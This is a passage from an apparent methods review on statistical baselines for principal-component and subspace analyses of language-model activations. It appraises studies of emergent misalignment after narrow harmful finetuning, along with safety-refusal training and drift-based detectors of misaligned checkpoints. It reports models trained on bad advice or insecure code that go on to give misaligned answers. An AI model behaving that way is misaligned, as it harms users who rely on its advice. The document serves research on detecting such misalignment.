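If the choice of question accounts for 65% of the variance, the first seven components explain at least 65% of it, even if every answer is harmless. The 400 answers then estimate the overall mean only about as precisely as 12 independent answers would.

Activations from the last token of the prompt are an extreme case. The model computes them before it samples an answer, so all 50 rows for a question are identical. Then $W$ is zero, and seven components explain 100% of the variance.

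A better design uses many more questions and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Punglia and colleagues resampled 250 problems 4,000 times, keeping each problem's eleven translations together. Resampling with replacement makes dimension counts too low, because a resample of eight questions contains only about five different ones on average. Leaving out one question at a time avoids the duplicates. When comparing two models, researchers can also resample the same questions for both, which should cancel much of this bias.

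Researchers should also fit the components on one half of the questions and measure their share of the variance on the other half. In pure noise with 250 rows and 2,560 dimensions, ten components explain about 7% of the variance in the data used to fit them, but only 0.4% in new data. The split must be by question, because if answers to the same question appear in both halves, components that only distinguish the eight questions will seem to generalize.

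Data can still look high-dimensional when only held-out variance is counted. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* counts only the variance in brain responses that generalizes to held-out data, and still finds signals spread over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. Held-out variance also cannot be used to choose the number of components, because adding a component never lowers the captured share. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) analyzes bi-cross-validation, a method for choosing that number by holding out some columns as well as some rows.

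A further check measures how much variance the components from harmful answers capture in harmless answers to new questions. If they capture just as much as in harmful answers, they describe the model's answers in general.

### Random walks for training trajectories

Checkpoints saved during finetuning need a different null model, because each one starts from the last. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated the spectrum of a path whose steps are all random. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, independent steps are nearly at right angles. After centering, the eigenvalues for a walk of *n* steps of length one are then

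$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2},$$

and they add up to about $n^2/6$. Component *k* therefore holds a share of

$$p_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The formula gives 60.8% of the variance for the first component, 76.0% for the first two together and 94.2% for the first ten. The participation ratio is exactly 2.5, although the walk has no preferred direction. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the shares closely matched the formula. An intermediate equation in the paper uses the total before centering, which would make the shares add up to only a third, but the final formula is correct. The text also rounds 76% up to about 80%.

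Parallel analysis does not detect this effect. Shuffling each coordinate destroys the order of the checkpoints, and the first component of the shuffled data would hold only about 0.2% of the variance, so the random walk's 61% would look highly significant.

A researcher can build a null model for a training run by taking the changes between successive checkpoints, randomly flipping the sign of each whole change, and adding them up again. This keeps the size of every step but removes any consistent direction. With only six checkpoints, equal steps at right angles to each other put 64% of the variance in the first component, even though they share no direction.

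Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, roughly followed the random-walk spectrum during training, except that the first component was larger. They interpreted this as steady movement in one direction. Harmless training can also produce steady movement, so testing a claim about harmful finetuning also requires the trajectory of a harmless run.

The same problem can affect plots of activations from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to the outputs of earlier layers. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* warns that random updates produce smooth curves in these plots, and that researchers may mistake the curves for stages of processing.

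### The weakest useful baseline for each claim

A baseline can refute a claim only if the two predict different results. The table gives the least demanding baseline that could refute each claim, so a claim that passes may still fail a stricter test.

| Claim | Weakest baseline that could refute it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The components are more than sampling noise | Marchenko-Pastur edge | The eigenvalues lie below the edge |
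| The coordinates vary together | Each coordinate shuffled independently | The shuffled data have eigenvalues as large |
| Finetuning concentrated the activations | Unmodified model reading the same tokens | The original model has the same spectrum |
| Harmful training data concentrated them | Same model after harmless finetuning of equal size | The harmless finetune has the same spectrum |
| Misaligned answers vary in fewer directions than aligned ones | Labels shuffled within each question | Shuffled labels often give as large a difference |
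| Harmful requests vary in unusually few directions | Harmless prompts matched in topic, length and template | The harmless prompts need as few components |
| A harm direction lies unusually far inside the top components | Gaussian data with the measured covariance | Random differences have as large a share there |
| The same few directions hold most of the variance on new questions | Components fitted on one half of the questions and measured on the other | Their share falls sharply on the new questions |
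| Training moved the model mainly along a few directions | High-dimensional random walk | The first component holds about 61% and the first ten about 94% |

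## What the spectrum of base-to-finetuned differences adds

Running the original model on the same tokens gives a baseline for the finetuned model's spectrum. But comparing only the two spectra ignores that each row of one activation matrix matches a row of the other, with the same token, text and layer. Subtracting the matched rows before applying PCA removes whatever the two models have in common, which is usually most of the variance. The spectrum of the differences then shows how the effect of finetuning varies from token to token, which is closer to the subject of most claims about harmful finetuning.

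### Subtracting before decomposing

Let $h_i$ be the original model's activation for token $i$ and $h_i'$ the finetuned model's. The matrix $D = H^{\text{ft}} - H^{\text{base}}$ has the rows $\delta_i = h_i' - h_i$, and their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\delta) = \Sigma_{\text{ft}} + \Sigma_{\text{base}} - C - C^\top,$$

where $C$ is the cross-covariance between the two models' activations. To see what cancels, write $h = s + u$ and $h' = s + w$, where $s$ is the part that both models compute identically. Then $\delta = w - u$, so

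$$\mathrm{Cov}(\delta) = \mathrm{Cov}(w - u).$$

The shared part $s$ is gone, however large its variance was.

Suppose the original model's activations have variance 900 along one loud direction, which tracks the prompt's topic, and variance 1 along each of 99 quiet directions. Finetuning shifts the activations of half the prompts, chosen without regard to topic, by 4 units along one quiet direction, which adds 4 to the variance along that direction. The table shows both spectra for this example and two variations on it.

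| Effect of finetuning | Top share, raw spectrum | Difference spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | Empty |
| 4-unit shift on half the prompts | 89.7% | 100% along the quiet direction |
| The same, and the loud direction grows by 10% | 91.4% | 69% loud, 31% quiet |
| 4-unit shift on every prompt | 90.1% | Empty after centering |

The spectrum of base-to-finetuned differences consists entirely of the new direction. In the raw spectra, the same change appears only as a drop from 90.1% to 89.7%, so a researcher comparing them would reasonably conclude that nothing had happened.

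A real signal can account for little of the variance in activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) examines a model finetuned on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe on the activations could identify which of the two datasets a test item belonged to. But the two groups overlapped completely in a plot of the first two principal components of the raw activations. The first component held under 7% of the variance, and the first ten together held under 30%.

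Finetuning can also change a raw spectrum visibly. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained a small transformer on an artificial language and then taught it to answer every unsafe instruction with the same "null" token. The first component's share of the variance on unsafe inputs grew to about 62%. On safe inputs it was about 12%, and the spectrum hardly changed during finetuning. The activations on unsafe inputs may have collapsed toward one direction because those inputs now all had the same correct answer, which made most of the differences between them irrelevant to the output.

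The third row of the table shows the main weakness of differences, which is that they can retain all the anisotropy they were supposed to remove. If finetuning scales a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ by a factor of $1 + \epsilon_i$, that direction contributes $\epsilon_i^2\lambda_i$ to the difference covariance. A 10% change to the loud direction contributes 9, more than twice as much as the behavior. If finetuning scales every direction by the same 10%, the difference spectrum has the same proportions as the raw one, with 90.1% in the first component.

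Massive activations make this worse. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along a fixed direction and finetuning changes that value by 2%, the variance of the differences along that direction rises by about 4, as much as the behavior adds in the example. It is therefore safer to remove tokens with extreme norms from both matrices before subtracting.

A difference component along a quiet direction can also mislead. Suppose finetuning only rotates the loud direction by 5 degrees toward a quiet one, which leaves the raw spectrum unchanged. The difference spectrum then has 99.9% of its variance in a single component, which lies almost entirely along the quiet direction and looks like something new. But the scores on this component still reflect the topic of the prompt. A researcher can detect this by correlating each token's score on the difference component with its scores on the original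 model's top components.

Subtracting the base model's activations can also remove structure that a behavior relies on, if both models share it. The persona components that Lu and colleagues found were nearly the same in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. Subtraction would erase these components to the extent that each role also has the same position along them in both versions. A difference spectrum describes what finetuning changed, which may be much less than what the behavior relies on.

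### Choices that change the answer

Centering matters even more for differences than for raw activations. In the last row of the table, centering leaves an empty difference spectrum, although the finetuned model may behave very differently from the base model. Without centering, the same data give a single component that accounts for 100% of the spectrum.

Real differences are rarely exactly constant, but centering can still determine the result, as it could for Shah and colleagues' probe weights. Suppose 40 difference vectors have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.95. Without centering, the first component accounts for 95.1% of the total squared length. After centering, the remaining variance is spread equally over 39 directions, with 2.6% in each. Reporting the mean shift separately, along with its share of the total squared length, avoids the ambiguity.

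The choice of prompts determines how much of a shift remains after centering. By the same formula as for massive activations, a 4-unit shift adds a variance of 4 when half the prompts trigger it, 1.44 when a tenth do, and zero when all or none do. Safety finetuning seems to produce shifts that only some prompts trigger. In the synthetic model that Jain and colleagues studied, the weight change had a substantial effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. A difference spectrum computed on only harmful prompts would mostly miss such a shift, because centering would remove it along with the mean.

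Both models must also read the same text. If each writes its own answer, the rows no longer correspond, and the differences include everything that distinguishes one answer from another. If the two answers have nothing in common, their variances add. In the example, the loud direction then has variance 1,800 out of 2,002, or 89.9%, and the direction of the behavior has 0.3%. Subtracting two such answers from the same model would put 90.1% in the first component. Nothing cancels in the subtraction, so the spectrum is nearly the same as that of the raw activations.

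The remedy is to have one model write the answers and then feed them to both. If the finetuned model writes them, they contain the harmful content, but both models may represent that content in the same way, and whatever they represent identically cancels in the difference. If the original model writes them, they contain little harmful content, so they may not trigger the changed behavior. Several of the studies below avoid the problem by recording activations only on the prompt.

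### Why low rank is likely after any finetuning

An adapter of rank $r$ adds the vector $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ to the output of its weight matrix, where $x$ is the input, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $B$ has $r$ columns. This vector is a combination of those $r$ columns whatever the training data were, so a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix produces differences at that matrix's output with 100% of their variance in one component. The limit of $r$ components does not hold in later layers, which transform the addition nonlinearly, or for the total effect of adapters on every layer, as in Gulati and Raval's models.

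In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can describe behavior they learned in finetuning, such as a model trained on risky gambles calling itself risk-seeking. They used rank-1 adapters on one layer, took the first principal component of the base-to-finetuned activation differences over 20 tokens, and added a multiple of it to the original model's activations.

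| Learned behavior | Self-aware answers with the adapter | With the first component only |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 76% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | 66% | 64% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | 56% | 53% |

With a rank-1 adapter, one component was almost certain to capture the differences. The more informative result is that a fixed vector did nearly as well as an adapter whose contribution can vary from token to token.

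Higher-rank adapters can also end up using roughly one direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. The tasks included choosing safe or risky options, working out which city a code name stood for from its distances to other cities, and computing a simple function such as $3x+2$. They then compared the vectors that each adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter used roughly one direction out of a possible 64, even on text unrelated to its training.

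These tasks are mostly harmless, so a one-dimensional difference is not a sign of harmful training. It does not identify a unique direction for the learned behavior either. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly on the function task, and the vectors from different random seeds had low similarity to each other.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that, in mathematics training, trained steering vectors improved test scores about as much as full finetuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. Adapters usually closed the remaining gap. Constant vectors can therefore produce much of the improvement, although full finetuning could still have changed the activations in a more complicated way.

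A low-dimensional difference spectrum therefore needs to be compared with the difference spectrum of a matched harmless finetune.

### Safety training in Llama 3.1 8B

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, give the most direct comparison between shifts and raw activations. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recognize and refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. One version used supervised finetuning. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each layer, they recorded activations at the first generated token before and after finetuning and fitted an affine map from one to the other:

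$$h' \approx Wh + b.$$

They then applied the SVD to $W - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and counted how many squared singular values they needed to reach a stated share of the total.

Pan and colleagues call this count the number of components that explain the variance of the shift, but it is a threshold rank of the *map*. The fitted shift is $(W - I)h + b$, and its covariance is

$$(W - I)\,\Sigma_{\text{base}}\,(W - I)^\top.$$

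The spectrum of base-to-finetuned differences depends on how much the original activations vary, while the singular values of the map $W - I$ do not. Suppose finetuning stretches the loud direction from the earlier example by 10% and one quiet direction by 50%. The squared singular values are 0.01 and 0.25, so the quiet direction holds 96% of the map's spectrum. The variances of the actual differences are 9 and 0.25, so the loud direction holds 97% of the difference spectrum. Loud directions cannot dominate the map's spectrum just by being loud, but that spectrum can give a large share to a change that hardly ever matters on real prompts.

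The SVD also leaves out $b$. If finetuning added the same vector to every activation, $W$ would equal $I$ and the map's spectrum would be empty. The near-constant vectors that Wang and colleagues found would not appear in it.

For supervised finetuning, the threshold rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every cut-off Pan and colleagues tried. It then peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer, whereas for DPO it kept rising. They suspect that the preference data led to more varied outputs. Their appendix suggests a more specific reason. In supervised finetuning, the target output was a label, safe or unsafe, and choosing between two labels requires only one direction at the last layer. The DPO model had to begin a full answer or a refusal in many different ways. The final rank of 1 for supervised finetuning may therefore reflect the answer format.

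The ranks may also depend on how the map was fitted. If each of the 2,600 training prompts supplied one activation, there were fewer activations than the 4,096 coordinates, so infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly. The singular values then depend on which of these maps the fitting procedure selects.

The results on prediction do not depend on the rank. Pan and colleagues used individual components as the weights of a linear classifier that separates refusals from compliant answers. In the later layers, the first component of the shift predicted refusal with high accuracy. Even the best component taken directly from the finetuned model's activations failed to predict it. Both tests used the same model and behavior, so this is good evidence that decomposing the shift can find behavior-related directions that a raw spectrum misses.

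Components other than the first also predicted refusal. The best of the first 100 shift components did so about as well as a probe trained for the purpose, although all of the components were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction. Some smaller components responded to stylistic features of the prompts, such as words that set up a fictional scenario or mentions of ChatGPT. These features were common in the disguised requests used for training, so part of the shift's dimensionality comes from the variety of the training prompts.

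Two features of the design made a good result more likely. Half the prompts were harmful, which is the proportion that maximizes the variance from a shift affecting only harmful prompts. The finetuning was also meant to separate those prompts from the rest. In emergent misalignment, the training data concern one narrow topic and the behavior appears elsewhere, so the largest component of the shift could easily reflect the topic rather than the behavior. Pan and colleagues did not compare their spectrum with one from harmless finetuning.

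### Harmless and harmful finetuning in the same direction

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did include harmless finetuning in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They trained four models of 7–9 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests, and grade-school math problems (GSM8K). They repeated each run with three random seeds. To measure a run's effect, they fed the model 115 neutral prompts before and after finetuning and averaged the differences in activation at the last token of each prompt.

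Each run thus gives one vector, its mean shift, which Nghiem and colleagues call drift. PCA on these vectors shows how finetuning runs differ from one another, but not the variation between prompts, which the averaging removes. A centered difference spectrum for one model does almost the reverse, keeping the variation between prompts and removing the mean shift.

In the full activation space, a few components explained nearly everything.

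| Model | First component | Top five | Null model, 95th percentile for the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 97.0% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9% | 96.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.4% | 98.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 99.5% | 24.2% |

The first component exceeds the null model by 24.1 to 53.6 percentage points, but this gap is not decisive because each PCA used only 12 vectors. The models' activation spaces differ, so each model needed its own PCA, with one vector for each combination of four datasets and three seeds. After centering, these vectors span at most 11 dimensions. If the three seeds of a dataset give similar drifts, as seems likely, there are effectively only four different vectors, which span at most three dimensions. The top five components would then almost automatically explain close to 100% of the variance.

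The null model does not account for this. It replaces each run's drift with a random vector of the same length, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A simple calculation shows how easy this null model is to beat. Suppose the three seeds agree perfectly, while the four datasets move the model in four perpendicular directions.

| Length of the four drifts | First component | Null model | Gap |
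|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 33% | about 9% | 24 points |
| One three times as long as the others | 78% | about 27% | 51 points |

These gaps cover almost the whole reported range, even though no two datasets in the calculation share a direction. Comparison with the null model therefore rules out unrelated runs, but it can't show that different datasets move the model in a shared direction. A stricter null model would draw one random direction per dataset and use it for all three seeds.

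Most of the paper's analysis uses a smaller space with seven coordinates, one for each trait, such as honesty, harmlessness or power-seeking. Nghiem and colleagues obtained each trait's direction by comparing the original model's activations under system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. Across all 48 runs, the first component in this space accounted for 78.6% of the variance. A high share is expected here because there are only seven coordinates and the trait directions are correlated. Randomly directed drift reached 54.5% at the 95th percentile, so 78.6% is still clearly above chance, but by much less than a reader might assume from that figure alone.

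In Llama and Gemma, finetuning on GSM8K math problems and finetuning on bad medical advice moved the model in practically the same direction in trait space, differing only in how far they moved it. Drifts in these models generally had cosine similarities of about 0.98 with the main axis, regardless of how misaligned the model became. A researcher with only the medical run would probably have called this axis a misalignment direction. In Mistral and Qwen, harmless drifts were smaller and less aligned with the axis.

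Mathematics and medicine match on the seven traits, but Llama's drifts must vary in more ways than that match suggests in the full activation space. The first component there held 50.2% of the variance, and it would have held 100% if all the drifts lay along one line.

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a closely matched control using a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They had another model write a harmless answer to each prompt, and they finetuned every model on each version of the dataset. Models finetuned on the dangerous версion gave misaligned answers 7.4–26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.46% for the harmless version. Yet the harmless drift was 72% as long as the dangerous drift in Llama and 65% as long in Qwen. Much of the drift came from finetuning on that kind of prompt and answer, whether or not the content was dangerous.

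The size of the drift alone is not a reliable sign of misalignment either. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis but differed in the rest of their trait profiles, and one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time while the other did so 29.2% of the time. When Nghiem and colleagues trained detectors to flag dangerous checkpoints, a detector that used only the main axis missed 18.9% of them, and one that used all seven traits missed 1.8%. The best detector built on the top seven principal components of the full-space drift missed 18.0%, with the same false alarm rate as the trait detector. In the runs used to fit them, those components capture as much of the drift's variance as any seven directions can, but directions chosen for their meaning were much better for detecting misalignment.

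Adapter rank does not explain the main axis, since adapters of rank 4, 16 and 128 produced nearly the same one. Full finetuning also moved the models in similar directions on the dangerous datasets, but it reached its final drift within ten steps, so the length of the drift no longer tracked how far the misalignment had progressed.

### Mean shifts on unrelated text

Centering removes the mean shift from a difference spectrum, but that shift can be the most informative part in narrowly finetuned models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, others had become misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice, several had been trained to play a word-guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from lists of numbers.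 For each model, they averaged the middle-layer activation differences at the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.

The averages were related to the finetuning even though the text was not. Minder and colleagues inserted them into a prompt designed to make the model name related words, and 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning topic. For example, the model trained on risky financial advice gave "stocks" and "investing". Minder and colleagues then gave the results to an AI agent and had it work out the purpose of the finetuning. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no activation differences.

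To find out what the mean shift does, Minder and colleagues replaced the finetuned model's activation along that direction with the original model's. Predictions on the finetuning data became worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that finetuning had overfit them to predict their training topic even in unrelated text. In Gemma, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than in the control, which used the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens. This is a sensible control because such a difference has the anisotropy of real activations.

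The shift seems to come from the narrowness of the data. Both the misaligned models and models trained on false facts about cake baking showed it. Adding one ordinary document for every ten finetuning documents reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the finetuning. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A harmless control for a narrow harmful finetune therefore has to be equally narrow. If a model trained only on bad medical advice shows a larger mean shift than one trained on varied chat, the difference could come entirely from the medical model's single topic.

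Mixing in ordinary text can also weaken what the model learns. In the Llama model, the smallest mixture removed the trace but also reduced how far the model adopted the false facts. So a weak mean shift may mean that the finetuning was less narrow or that it was less effective.

### Differences on training and test prompts

In emergent misalignment, a finetuned model behaves harmfully on prompts unlike its training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests whether finetuning changes activations in the same directions on these prompts as on prompts like the training data. It compares activations on the prompts alone before and after finetuning two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice.

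The method fits principal components $v_1, \dots, v_k$ to the differences on training prompts, whose mean is $\mu$. It then rebuilds the difference $x$ for each test prompt from that mean and those components:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle x - \mu, v_j\rangle\, v_j.$$

At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ rose steadily with the number of components and reached about 0.7–0.9 with 128. Finetuning therefore changed the activations on training and test prompts in related ways. But these similarities mean that even 128 components explained only about 49–81% of the squared length of the change on test prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that finetuning merely adds one constant vector.

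The formula adds the mean back, so the similarity reflects both a mean shift shared by training and test prompts and variation around it in shared directions. Reporting the similarity at $k = 0$, where only the mean remains, separates the two effects. The paper also computes the similarity with the mean alone. Adding the mean training shift to the original activations of test prompts brought them closer to their finetuned values in the middle layer, with some exceptions in the last layer.

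Finetuning changed activations more predictably on test prompts whose original activations resembled those of the training prompts. At the middle layer, the overlap between a test prompt's original activation and the top 128 components of the training prompts accounted for about 84% of the variation in how well the method reconstructed the prompt's base-to-finetuned difference. Overlap with random directions accounted for about 3%. The relationship was much weaker in the last layer, where the figures were 26% and 4%.

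Random directions are a weak control here because real activations share high-variance directions. Components from unrelated harmless prompts, a planned addition to the paper, would show how much of the 84% is specific to the training data. A harmless finetune on the same training prompts would test whether the overlap is specific to misalignment. If its components rebuilt the harmful model's differences on test prompts just as well, the overlap would come from the prompts and the finetuning procedure.

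## Whether two behaviors share a subspace

A spectrum shows how many directions are prominent but not which ones. If the activations for each of two harmful behaviors spread evenly over four directions, both spectra have four components that each explain 25% of the variance, whether the behaviors share all four directions or none. Showing that several behaviors share one subspace therefore requires comparing the directions themselves. That comparison needs a baseline, because unrelated transformer activations often point in similar directions.

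### Principal angles and overlap

The standard comparison uses principal angles. The first principal angle between two *k*-dimensional subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the *k*-th. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $U_a^\top U_b$. Averaging their squares gives a normalized overlap,

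$$\Omega = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_a^\top U_b\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The expected overlap between random subspaces is $k/d$, because a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has on average $1/d$ of its squared length along any axis, and so $k/d$ inside a fixed $k$-dimensional subspace. For four directions in 5,120 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.00078.

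Because the overlap is an average, different arrangements can give the same value. Two four-dimensional subspaces have an overlap of 0.5 if they share two directions and are otherwise perpendicular, but also if all four principal angles between them are 45°.

Estimation error lowers the measured overlap. In the earlier example with 250 activations, the top component had a squared cosine of 0.41 with the true direction. Two such components from separate samples of the same behavior would have a cosine of about 0.41 with each other, and so a squared cosine of 0.17, although the true value is 1. The error can be larger when the *k*-th and next eigenvalues are close. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard bound in which the possible error in the subspace is inversely proportional to the gap between those eigenvalues. If the fourth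 and fifth components hold nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can swap them.

A researcher can measure this error by splitting the data. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors for 1,036 concepts, such as warmth versus coldness, from sets of stories. It also builds two vectors per concept from separate halves of the stories and compares their agreement to the concept's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbor. In all three models, every concept was separated from its nearest neighbor by more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. Without such a check, a low overlap could mean either that two behaviors differ or that the researcher had too little data.

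### Why random directions are too easy to beat

The value $k/d$ assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is far from true of activations. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent vectors with mean zero and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(x^\top y)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|y\|^2} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}},$$

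where the last step uses the participation ratio in the trace form that Schaeffer and colleagues give. The typical squared cosine between two unrelated vectors is therefore about one over the participation ratio, as long as their lengths do not vary too much.

| Participation ratio | Typical size of the cosine |
|---|---|
| 5,120 (equal variance in 5,120 dimensions) | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
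| 2 | 0.71 |

A cosine of 0.3 between two harm directions is more than 20 times the typical value for random directions if variance is equal across all 5,120 dimensions, but it is unremarkable if the participation ratio is 10. Similarly, if all the variation lies evenly in ten directions, two random four-dimensional subspaces within them overlap by 4/10 on average, compared with 4/5,120 if it is spread evenly across all dimensions.

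A shared mean raises cosines further, as in the models Holmström and colleagues measured. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.65 between random text and image activations from the middle layers of the model UniAR. Subtracting one activation from another, as many steering methods do, cancels the shared mean but not the uneven spread around it.

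A null model can also mislead when it spreads variance only somewhat more evenly than the data does. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) tests artificial vectors that have unequal variances but no other structure. The null model used their covariance, smoothed slightly toward equal variance, and this smoothing alone put one geometric statistic 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations above the null.

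*SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, compares a steering vector with three increasingly strict baselines: random directions in the full space, random directions inside the top eight principal components of the activations, and averages of the same paired differences after randomly flipping their signs. Sign-flipping keeps the most structure, but if all the differences are nearly the same vector, any sign-flipped average is nearly a multiple of that vector, so its cosine with the original direction is close to 1 or −1. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how much alignment the flipped averages retain.

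Comparing a labeled subspace with high-variance directions found without labels can reverse a conclusion drawn from comparing it with random directions. Punglia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize which of eleven languages an activation came from, then removed a ten-dimensional language subspace from the activations. In three of four models, accuracy fell from 100% to 24–36%. Removing ten random directions had no effect, but removing the top ten principal components, computed without language labels, lowered accuracy in the same three models to 19–36%. The drop was therefore not evidence that the labeled subspace was specific to language, as the random comparison alone had suggested. The subspace also didn't contain all the information about language, since classifiers retrained after its removal were still right more than 99% of the time.

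### Persona subspaces in four domains

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf asks whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful finetuning, represents recklessness the same way in medicine, finance, sports and code. For each subject, Nadaf built the four-dimensional persona subspace described earlier, along with comparison subspaces from contrasts in style (formal or casual, for example) and in topic.

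| Contrast | Mean overlap between domains | Ratio to random subspaces | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 | 45° |
| Style | 0.801 | 1,026 | 25° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 583 | 50° |

The persona overlap is similar for all six pairs of domains, from 0.479 to 0.545, so the average is not due to one close pair. The ratio of 657 rules out that the subspaces point in unrelated directions of the full 5,120-dimensional space. But it is weak evidence of anything specific to personas, because topic contrasts score nearly as high and style contrasts score higher.

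Nadaf replies that comparing these overlaps with each other is not a fair test of whether persona is a kind of style. The difference between formal and casual wording is much the same in medicine and in code, so style subspaces from different domains should overlap strongly either way. The better test is whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. Nadaf combined the four domains' subspaces into an eight-dimensional core for each type of contrast and measured the overlap between cores. The persona core overlapped the style core at 0.182 and the topic core at 0.097, both below a limit of 0.30 fixed in advance.

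This is good evidence that the persona core differs from the style core. But style could still account for more than 18% of the persona differences, because the overlap counts all eight directions equally. One persona direction lying entirely inside the style core would add only 1/8, or 0.125, to the overlap. In each domain, the largest persona direction held roughly 43–50% of the squared length of the differences. If that direction lies inside the style core, style could account for almost half of the persona differences while the overlap stayed at 0.182. Measuring how much of the persona differences' squared length falls inside the style core would show how much style accounts for.

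Nadaf also tested the separation by shuffling the persona and comparison labels among the eight domain subspaces, and reports p-values of 0.015 for style and 0.009 for topic. As with the eight questions earlier, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels. Here, swapping the two groups leaves the overlap unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, and both reported values are too low.

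The overlaps between cores also give a rough estimate of a fairer baseline. Random eight-dimensional subspaces would overlap at 0.182 in a space of about 44 dimensions, and at 0.097 in a space of about 82. Random four-dimensional subspaces would overlap at about 0.09 and 0.05 in the same spaces. The persona overlap of 0.513 is 6 to 11 times as large. This still suggests real sharing between domains, though much less strongly than a factor of 657 would.

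Nadaf also reports that the persona core captures 89–94% of each domain's subspace, against a chance level of 0.00078. This adds little to the overlap of 0.513, from which it follows almost automatically. The core consists of the top eight directions of the four subspaces, which have 16 directions between them, so it would capture half of each subspace on average even if all four were perpendicular. If each domain had two directions common to all four and two of its own, the pairwise overlap would be 0.5 and the core would capture 87.5%.

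Some of the sharing may also come from the prompts. All the persona prompts use the same sentence with different descriptions of a reckless or careful writer, so their similar wording could shift the activations in similar ways in every domain without affecting what the model does. The evidence that these directions matter for behavior comes from Nadaf's experiments that remove or inject them.

### Three harmful finetunes

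Nadaf also compared the activation shifts in three published models finetuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. A cosine-based index of how closely the three shifts agree averaged 0.90 over 24 layers and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94.

Random directions in 5,120 dimensions give a value of 0.014, but Nadaf used matched adapters with random weights as a stricter baseline. These gave an index of 0.11, about eight times higher, even after Nadaf removed a component common to the shifts. By the formula above, 0.11 is the typical cosine at a participation ratio of about 83. The real finetunes are far above this baseline too, so their agreement is not a side effect of passing arbitrary weight changes through the same network.

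Random adapters are untrained, however, so they cannot show whether the common direction is specific to harm. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless mathematics training and bad medical advice moved two models in practically the same direction in their seven-trait space. The three harmful models could share a direction partly because they all learned to give short advice in a similar format. Testing this would require finetuning models on good medical, financial and sports advice.

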